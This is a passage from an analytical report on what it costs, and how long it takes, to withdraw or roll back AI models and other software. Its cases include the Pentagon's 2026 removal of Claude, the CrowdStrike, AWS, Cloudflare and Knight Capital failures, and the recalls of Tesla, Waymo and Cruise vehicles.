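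News reports give different dates for the Pentagon's decision because it came in several steps. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months from that day to phase it out. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). The designation dates from 3 March, when Hegseth made the formal decisions under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). O'Brien and Toropin reported that Anthropic received the notice on 4 March and that the department announced it on 5 March.

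The first part of the work went faster than the rest. In mid-June, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). On 10 September, two weeks after the six months ended, Emil Michael, who runs the department's research, said the figure for its classified systems was about 90%. He told reporters that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, the department announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

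The June figure covers AI workflows in general and the September figure covers only classified systems, so the two may not be comparable. If they are, the first two-thirds of the move took about three and a half months and the last third took nearly four, which would fit a department that moved its simplest work first.

Sources disagree about whether Maven had stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Several people familiar with the department's AI told the BBC that Claude was part of Maven, and some said the department was still using Claude in the week before its October statement, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had moved its main functions while some users kept older workflows. Michael also had a reason to describe the removal as a success, and the BBC's sources included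 contractors who may have preferred Claude.

Even the October statement leaves some doubt. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he replied that it was not using Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the uses Anthropic refuses to allow. That answer doesn't rule out other uses, such as office work or research.

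The date when people stopped using Claude also isn't the date when their work recovered. Michael told Vincent that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. But faster answers aren't necessarily reliable, and neither Michael nor the contractor who complained to Reuters about Grok's inconsistency gave measurements of anyone's work.

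Another official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. This difference is a poor measure of what the department lost, because the official blamed it on features missing from the department's unclassified AI platform, such as API access, agents and email, rather than on the quality of the models that had replaced Claude.

### What did the Pentagon's removal cost?

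Neither the department nor its contractors seem to have published a total cost. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" and said the department would lose productivity, but he gave no dollar figure. The $200 million contract is revenue for the vendor and doesn't measure the department's loss.

Anthropic's own accounts would be an even worse guide. In its share prospectus, the company warned that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the government's actions, but contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The dispute may even have won Anthropic customers elsewhere, though that would not have helped an analyst who had gone back to Excel. The company said more than a million people signed up for Claude each day in the week after the ban, a surge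 that O'Brien and Toropin attributed to people who supported its position.

The department may also have benefited from the change. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company supplied it. If the department now keeps several models ready, the next removal should cost less, and some of its 2026 spending would count as an investment. It could have bought the same protection for less, though, if it had not been working to a deadline during a war.

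### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations, each made under a different law, in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The judge blocked it permanently. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government had to win only one of the cases. The department could therefore continue to exclude Claude from its systems and contracts.

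On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). If Anthropic wins, the department could stay with its new suppliers or return to Claude, which would mean paying for a second switch.

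### How the cases compare

The removals differ most in how deeply people had embedded the model and in what they could use instead.

| Case | Notice | Depth of embedding | Fallback | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None | Very shallow; the update was three days old | The previous version | A day or two after the decision |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Personal habits, some more than a year old | GPT-5 | Days for subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back |
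| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None | Very shallow; the model was three days old | Older Claude models | Probably hours or days with an older model; 19 days until Fable 5 returned |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | Security testing at selected organisations | Older Claude models and human experts | 14 days for some US organisations; longer for others |
| Claude at the Defense Department, 2026 | Six months | Deep; part of classified systems and daily work | Models from other companies; sometimes spreadsheets | More than seven months to stop using Claude; unknown for normal work |

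Trump told most agencies to stop using Claude immediately and gave six months only to those that depended on it. He allowed the Pentagon more time because removing Claude there was going to be hard. This case had the longest notice and the longest recovery, but the notice didn't cause the delay. Kim's comparison of planned retirements is weak, but it is better evidence about the effect of notice because it covers more cases and the users are similar.

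The table also can't separate the effect of embedding from the effect of the fallback. Users of Fable 5 had hardly embedded it and had a nearly equal model from the same company. The Pentagon had embedded Claude deeply and had few approved alternatives when the removal began. Lockheed Martin used language models but expected little disruption because it already had other suppliers, which hints that a good fallback matters by itself. But this was only a forecast, and the company had a reason to reassure its customers and investors.

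None of these removals took away a deeply embedded model without notice. The Pentagon came closest, but it kept using Claude while it prepared replacements. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. If the order had taken effect immediately, analysts who relied on Claude would have had to switch to spreadsheets and any other permitted models just as the war began.

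## What do past software failures show about the time and cost of a rollback?

Companies have far more experience with rolling back ordinary software than AI models, and some of that software was essential to airlines, banks and hospitals. After a large failure, the company responsible often publishes a timeline, which lets readers separate the time engineers took to correct the fault from the time customers took to recover. In three outages in 2024 and 2025, engineers took between 78 minutes and about three hours to correct the fault, but full recovery took from several hours to several weeks. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, the attempted rollback made the failure worse.

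### CrowdStrike: a quick rollback and a slow repair

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, reads settings files that specify what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike sends out new files so that the sensor can recognise new attacks without a new version of the program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between one of these files and the sensor. In February 2024, the company introduced a type of setting with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first, because the early files accepted any value in the last field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and this crashed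 all of Windows, not just Falcon, because part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating system.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty update file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that came online after 05:27 were not affected. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the sensor as a precaution, but that choice didn't apply to this type of file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

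The good file couldn't reach a computer that crashed before downloading it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart each computer, preferably on a wired connection, so that it might get the good file before it crashed again. If that failed, someone had to repair the computer by hand, and sometimes needed a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. For a server rented from a cloud company, staff could detach the disk, attach it to a working server, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July, three days after the failure. One could rescue a computer stuck in a loop of crashes, but only if it had a strong network connection.

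By 24 July, nearly six days after the release, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was above 97% of its earlier level. It reached about 99% on 29 July, which was close to normal because the number varies by about 1% from week to week. CrowdStrike was counting all its Windows sensors, including those on computers that had never crashed, although ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* gave the 97% as a share of the affected computers. If half the computers had crashed, a 3% shortfall would mean that 6% of those were still down. ITPro also reported that some companies took weeks to recover fully.

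Recovery times varied widely even within one industry. After the CrowdStrike outage, most airlines other than Delta restarted their systems within hours and returned to normal in a few days, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500. ITPro reported that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems and say Delta refused their help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta blames CrowdStrike for releasing the update with hardly any testing. CrowdStrike withdrew the file for every airline at the same time, so the speed of the withdrawal can't explain why their losses differed.

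### What the CrowdStrike failure cost

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Parametrix, which sells insurance against computer outages. Its report *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) put direct losses at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Direct losses here mean lost revenue and added expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix calculated them with its own financial model rather than from companies' accounts, and announced the result five days after the failure, when some customers were still repairing computers.

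Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that 124 companies, about a quarter of the list, were affected. It gives an average loss of $44 million, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. These must be averages for affected companies, because $5.4 billion divided among all 500 would be only about $11 million each. The estimated losses for airlines total $860 million. Delta says it lost more than $500 million, which would be over half of that total and more than three times the airline average.

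The estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies, public services and losses that spread from the affected companies to their customers, so the worldwide cost could be much higher. But lost revenue can overstate the loss to the economy, since some of Delta's passengers presumably paid another airline instead. Dividing $5.4 billion by 8.5 million computers doesn't give a meaningful cost per computer, because the losses cover 124 companies and the computers belong to organisations around the world.

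Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, based on the usual ratio in past studies. Large companies often agree to bear the first part of any loss themselves, and their policies cap the total payment. Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk analysts CyberCube. Some claims are also in dispute. United's insurer told a court that it owed nothing because third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

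Delta's $500 million is its own estimate of lost revenue and extra costs. A lawyer for CrowdStrike replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). The lawyer's figure is for legal liability, which can be far smaller than the customer's loss. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue much of its lawsuit, including its claim that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent (Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025)). CrowdStrike has also sued Delta. AJC reported in June 2026 that both suits were still pending, so no court had yet decided how much Delta lost.

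### Amazon Web Services: twelve more hours after the repair

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a fault in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault cut off DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services in northern Virginia depend on.

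One program drew up lists of addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of another program put the lists into effect. On the night of 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, another copy installed a much newer list, which the slow copy then replaced with its old one. The other copy was deleting old lists and deleted that one too, even though it was now in use. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address, and the software couldn't repair this without an engineer.

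Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. By then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2's management software uses DynamoDB to check in with each physical server every few minutes. Without these checks, the software's permission to use the servers gradually expired, and EC2 could not start new virtual computers. Those already running continued to work normally.

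When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew its permissions. There were so many servers that the renewals timed out, which added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited new requests at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines. The permissions were back in place by 5:28 a.m.

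Virtual computers could now start, but a backlog of network settings left many of them unable to connect until 10:36 a.m. As a result, the software that checks servers and spreads traffic across them wrongly classed healthy servers as broken. It kept taking them out of service and putting them back, so engineers switched off some of the automatic removals. AWS said the outage ended at 2:20 p.m., nearly 12 hours after it had corrected the original fault.

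Companies that ran call centres on Amazon Connect regained most functions early in the morning, but the service failed again from 7:04 a.m., when callers heard busy tones or silence. AWS's own support centre moved to another region as planned, but a system that checked customers' accounts returned wrong results and locked out legitimate users. AWS had set up the support centre to bypass that system if it stopped responding, but not if it returned wrong results. A company that switches to a backup AI model only when the main one stops responding would have the same weakness.

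AWS gave no estimate of its customers' losses, and outside estimates can differ greatly depending on which service the customers used. DynamoDB failed for less than 3 hours, while the whole event lasted about 14.5 hours, which Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* rounds to 15. AWS took about 28 hours to restore the last of its Redshift databases. A customer losing $10,000 an hour would lose roughly $29,000, $145,000 or $283,000 over these periods.

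An analyst can't simply scale the CrowdStrike estimate up or down either. Parametrix warns insurers against using it as their main guide to cloud failures, because those failures affect different industries. Healthcare companies bore the largest share of the CrowdStrike losses but are less exposed to failures at AWS and other cloud companies.

### Cloudflare: how a bot detector stopped web traffic

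Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, a program that visits websites automatically. The model reads a file that lists the traits, or features, it should use. Cloudflare's systems produce a new version of this file every five minutes and send it to the whole network (Cloudflare, 2025).

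On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that produced the bot detector's feature file began to list features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software crashed when the file exceeded the limit of 200. The crash also stopped the software's many other functions, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

Cloudflare's outage suggests that switching off an AI feature in business software leaves the rest of the product running only if programmers have prepared the product to work without the model. After the outage, Cloudflare said it would add more switches for turning off individual features across its network.

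Diagnosis took more than two hours, and the rollback took another 53 minutes. Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28 UTC. Because the database change was still spreading, the systems sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, happened to go down too. By 13:37, they were confident that the file was the cause and were working to restore an earlier version. They stopped new files from going out, tested the old one, sent it to the whole network by 14:30 and restarted the software.

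Most traffic then flowed normally, but some services needed restarting, and a rush of customers trying to log in slowed Cloudflare's control panel for almost another hour. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which Cloudflare was replacing. The same fault made this version give every request a score of zero, as if all visitors were bots, rather than crash. Websites that blocked bots turned away real people, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. Going back to an older version can therefore turn an obvious failure into one that is harder to see.

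### Knight Capital: a rollback that spread the fault

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012, Knight installed new code in this program for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US financial regulator, describes what went wrong.

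The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares, and didn't retest the function. When the new code was installed, a technician forgot to copy it to one of the program's eight servers. Orders with the setting switched on started Power Peg on that server, and it kept sending orders to the market because the counter no longer stopped it.

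Staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know the cause. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight, because incoming orders still had the setting switched on and now started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It was left with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC found that removing the code "worsened the problem" but didn't say how much of the loss the removal caused. Not all of the $460 million was a loss to the economy, since some of the traders on the other side got better prices than they otherwise would have.

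Knight restored the old code without restoring the conditions that had made it safe. A company that rolls back an AI model could make a similar mistake. Suppose a new model requests approval before making any payment, so the company removes the approval step from its own software. If the company later restores the older model, which never requested approval, payments will go out without anyone's approval.

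Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the losses, even if Knight did not know what was wrong. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for serious incidents and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### How far the comparison with AI holds

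How long the delay lasted after each repair depended heavily on whose computers still needed work. This suggests comparing each way of supplying an AI model with a different past failure.

| Failure | Time to correct the fault | Time to recover | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days for about 99% of sensors; weeks for some companies | A model stored on customers' devices |
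| AWS | About 2.5 hours | 14.5 hours; about 28 hours for some databases | A hosted model returning after a suspension |
| Cloudflare | About 3 hours | About 5.5 hours | A model built into a larger product |

All times are measured from the start of the failure. The CrowdStrike failure is close to a worst case for stored models, because the fault stopped computers from receiving the correction. If a car's model for answering drivers' questions were faulty, the car could usually still download an update. The AWS outage suggests that the developer of a hosted model may have to let customers back gradually after a suspension, since postponed requests could all arrive at once. Competing developers could face a similar rush of requests when the suspension starts.

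The costs of these failures are harder to apply to an AI shutdown than their recovery times are. CrowdStrike's customers lost the use of entire computers, including ones they might have used as a fallback. An office that loses a language model still has email, spreadsheets and its older software, so its daily loss is probably smaller. But CrowdStrike's customers got the same software back and didn't have to learn anything new. None of these failures can help estimate the switching costs of a permanent removal.

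These loss figures also combine the damage from a fault with the cost of removing it. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's file cost customers almost nothing, and nearly all of the $5.4 billion came from the crashes and the repairs that followed. A dangerous AI model may work well for most customers until its developer withdraws it, so the withdrawal would cause most of their loss. The break-even rule uses the cost of removal alone, which neither the $5.4 billion nor Knight's $460 million measures.

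### Is there a known good version of an AI model?

A rollback works best when engineers have a version they know is free of the fault. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each had an earlier file that had worked. But CrowdStrike's rollback left the flaw in its sensor, and the earlier file was safe only because it didn't trigger that flaw. CrowdStrike corrected the sensor's code on 25 July and planned to offer the correction to all customers by 9 August. When software caused a DNS failure at AWS, the company turned that software off worldwide until it could fix the underlying error.

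In each of these cases, engineers could trace the fault to a particular mistake. An AI model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and developers often can't identify the ones responsible for a fault. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 was close to an ordinary software rollback, because an update had made the model markedly worse and the previous version had been in use only days earlier. A rollback may not remove a dangerous ability, because earlier models may have it too. When Anthropic repeated the test behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5, older models found the same vulnerabilities, so if that ability was dangerous, going back to one of those models would not have removed the danger.

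A developer can test the older model before restoring it, but rare behaviour is easy to miss, whereas a computer crash is immediately obvious. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 similar conversations would have about a 37% chance of missing the problem. The developer would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

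More tests don't help if they all leave out the conditions that cause a fault. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases on its new type of setting, but all of them accepted any value in the 21st field, so repeating them would never have crashed a computer.

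## What do recalls of vehicles, aircraft and network equipment show?

Finding a repair and getting it into millions of products that people already own are separate problems. Car makers have to solve both under a regulator's supervision, so their recalls leave better public records than most software failures. Some of the products they have recalled since 2023 are AI systems that steer, brake and interpret the road.

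### How a car recall works

In the United States, a vehicle recall begins when a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, often under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The manufacturer has five working days to file a defect report, which describes the fault and the *remedy*, or repair, and gives the number of vehicles affected. It must then notify owners, repair the vehicles free of charge and report progress quarterly. The *completion rate* is the share of recalled vehicles that it has repaired.

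Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, limited where its cars could drive before recalling them in 2026. On 20 April, one of its cars, with nobody inside, detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. That day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Its safety board decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 vehicles. A letter from NHTSA (2026) dates the company's report to 1 May, five working days later, when Waymo was still developing the final remedy. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the first limits were evidently not enough there.

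A recall in this legal sense doesn't have to take anything out of use. Owners can usually keep driving with the faulty software until the repair arrives, and manufacturers sometimes finish the repair before the recall. Waymo finished correcting a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses on 17 November 2025, and decided to recall the software on 2 December. Manufacturers write the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, so the reports give the company's account of what went wrong.

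### What an over-the-air update saves

In a workshop recall, the maker pays for labour, and often parts, for every vehicle. Ford told investors in January 2021 that replacing airbag parts in about 3 million vehicles would cost $610 million, or about $200 each. General Motors (GM) put the cost of replacing batteries in about 140,000 Chevrolet Bolt electric cars at about $2 billion, or roughly $14,000 each.

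An over-the-air update avoids most of this. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles to change Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent the fix over the network. At Ford's $200 a vehicle, workshop visits would have cost Tesla about $400 million. If each visit also took two hours of an owner's time, worth $25 an hour, owners would have lost another $100 million. Makers rarely publish the cost of sending an update, but even at an assumed $2 per car for data and servers, Tesla would have spent about $4 million. This comparison exaggerates the saving somewhat, because Ford's figure includes new parts. A workshop visit just to install software would be cheaper. Engineers have to write and test the software either way.

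Updates over the network also reach more vehicles. NHTSA has estimated in the past that about a quarter of recalled vehicles never get their repair. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows how Tesla's Autopilot recall progressed:

| End of quarter | Vehicles remedied | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
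| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

After two years, 23,728 vehicles still had no remedy. Waymo can finish a recall faster because it owns its fleet and doesn't have to wait for owners to accept an update. In the two Waymo recalls for which filings give the dates, it updated every driverless car within two weeks.

### Did Tesla's Autopilot remedy work?

Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. Its update made warnings more prominent, added checks and let the car suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

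In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA tested the warnings with the driver-facing camera covered and found no difference in when they started before and after the update.

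Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, because the number has to be compared with the distance driven and the crash rate before the update. The test is stronger evidence, though only for that one condition. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion. The 98.8% completion rate shows that Tesla delivered the update to almost everyone, but it is weak evidence that the update made them safer.

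Some other Tesla remedies have fared better. The company recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because drivers could lose power steering, and corrected the fault with a remote update. Complaints fell after the update, according to The EV Report, and NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

NHTSA can also close a case because the harm is small. In April 2026, it ended an investigation of 2.59 million Teslas with a feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. The incidents had caused minor damage and no injuries, and Tesla had issued several updates, but the agency said closing the case didn't mean there was no defect (CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*). In July, it closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into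 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### A fault that software may not be able to correct

NHTSA is also examining whether Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras' view and warns the driver in time. FSD relies on cameras alone and still requires a driver's attention. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

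In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a later stage that often precedes a recall, and the case now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. It asked for this information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), along with everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in 2021.

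NHTSA has not ordered Tesla to add a sensor and may never do so, but remote updates save money only when software can fix the fault. If an update solved the problem, it might cost a few dollars a car to deliver. If 3.2 million cars each needed a new sensor that cost $500 to fit, the total would be $1.6 billion, and every car would have to go to a workshop. In the meantime, Tesla could turn the system off in poor visibility, which would restrict it without removing it entirely.

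### Waymo's repairs and the return of the same faults

The school bus fault started in August 2025, when a software release changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had already designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and this had caused no trouble around school buses before. After the release, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software classified them as blocking it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). As at Knight Capital, a change elsewhere made an old function dangerous.

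The first known incident of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a software fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it did so between 5 and 17 November. Waymo kept its cars on the road throughout. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, and wanted the cars kept away from schools at the start and end of the day (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

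A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy had worked, because "a majority of incidents" came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. That majority is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the update made no difference, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the corrected one for twelve. If there were 12 incidents in the first period and 13 in the second, most would have come after the remedy, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 80%, though 13 would still be too many for parents.

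Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026 after some had driven into construction zones. In April, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after removing them.

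On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and said the incidents had happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May.

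Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states. On 19 November, it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes but had no remedy ready (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the car news site AutoSpies (*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, 2026).

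The freeway ban probably costs much less than a full shutdown would. Waymo still serves passengers on ordinary streets, with more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The fallback is the same car on a slower route, so some trips will take longer and some passengers will choose another taxi.

These cases suggest that when updates are cheap, a company can try a repair more easily than it can confirm that the repair worked. A company that can send another update next month has less reason to wait until a repair is right than one that would have to pay $200 a car for each attempt, and other road users bear some of the risk if the first attempt fails. The same is true of a developer that patches a hosted model.

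### Cruise: a service that never came back

Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, was Waymo's main American rival until 2023. On 2 October that year, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. In November, it recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

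Cruise took weeks to correct the software, but the correction didn't restore the service. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed about 900 people, nearly a quarter of its staff. In 2024, it returned to a few cities with safety drivers. That December, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016.

GM spent most of that $10 billion before the crash and kept some of the technology for its own cars, so the figure isn't the cost of the suspension. GM also blamed the closure on growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so it might have closed the service eventually anyway. It expected the closure to save more than $1 billion a year, which gives some idea of what maintaining a suspended service can cost, since the company still has to pay for engineers, offices and vehicles when there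 are no passengers.

Cruise's passengers probably lost far less than GM did, because the fleet was small and they could take a taxi, a bus or a Waymo instead. When customers have embedded an AI model in their own systems, they may lose more than the developer does.

### When stopping is itself a hazard

A language model that stops answering usually causes no direct danger, but a stopped car can block a road. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped and held up traffic in San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise blamed a crowded mobile phone network during a music festival.

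A larger case came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff could not keep up. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

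The fault was in the fallback, which relied on a few people to help a few cars. One event left much of the fleet needing help at the same time. A regulator that ordered a whole fleet to stop at once could cause the same problem unless the cars could first finish their trips and park. AI agents that control machinery, or are halfway through a set of payments, may also need time to reach a safe stopping point.

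### Why the 737 MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and let it fly again on 18 November 2020, 616 days later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

The main cause was software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's corrected version would compare two sensors, act only once for each event and never push so hard that pilots couldn't pull back. Boeing had started on it after the first crash and expected to finish within weeks of the grounding.

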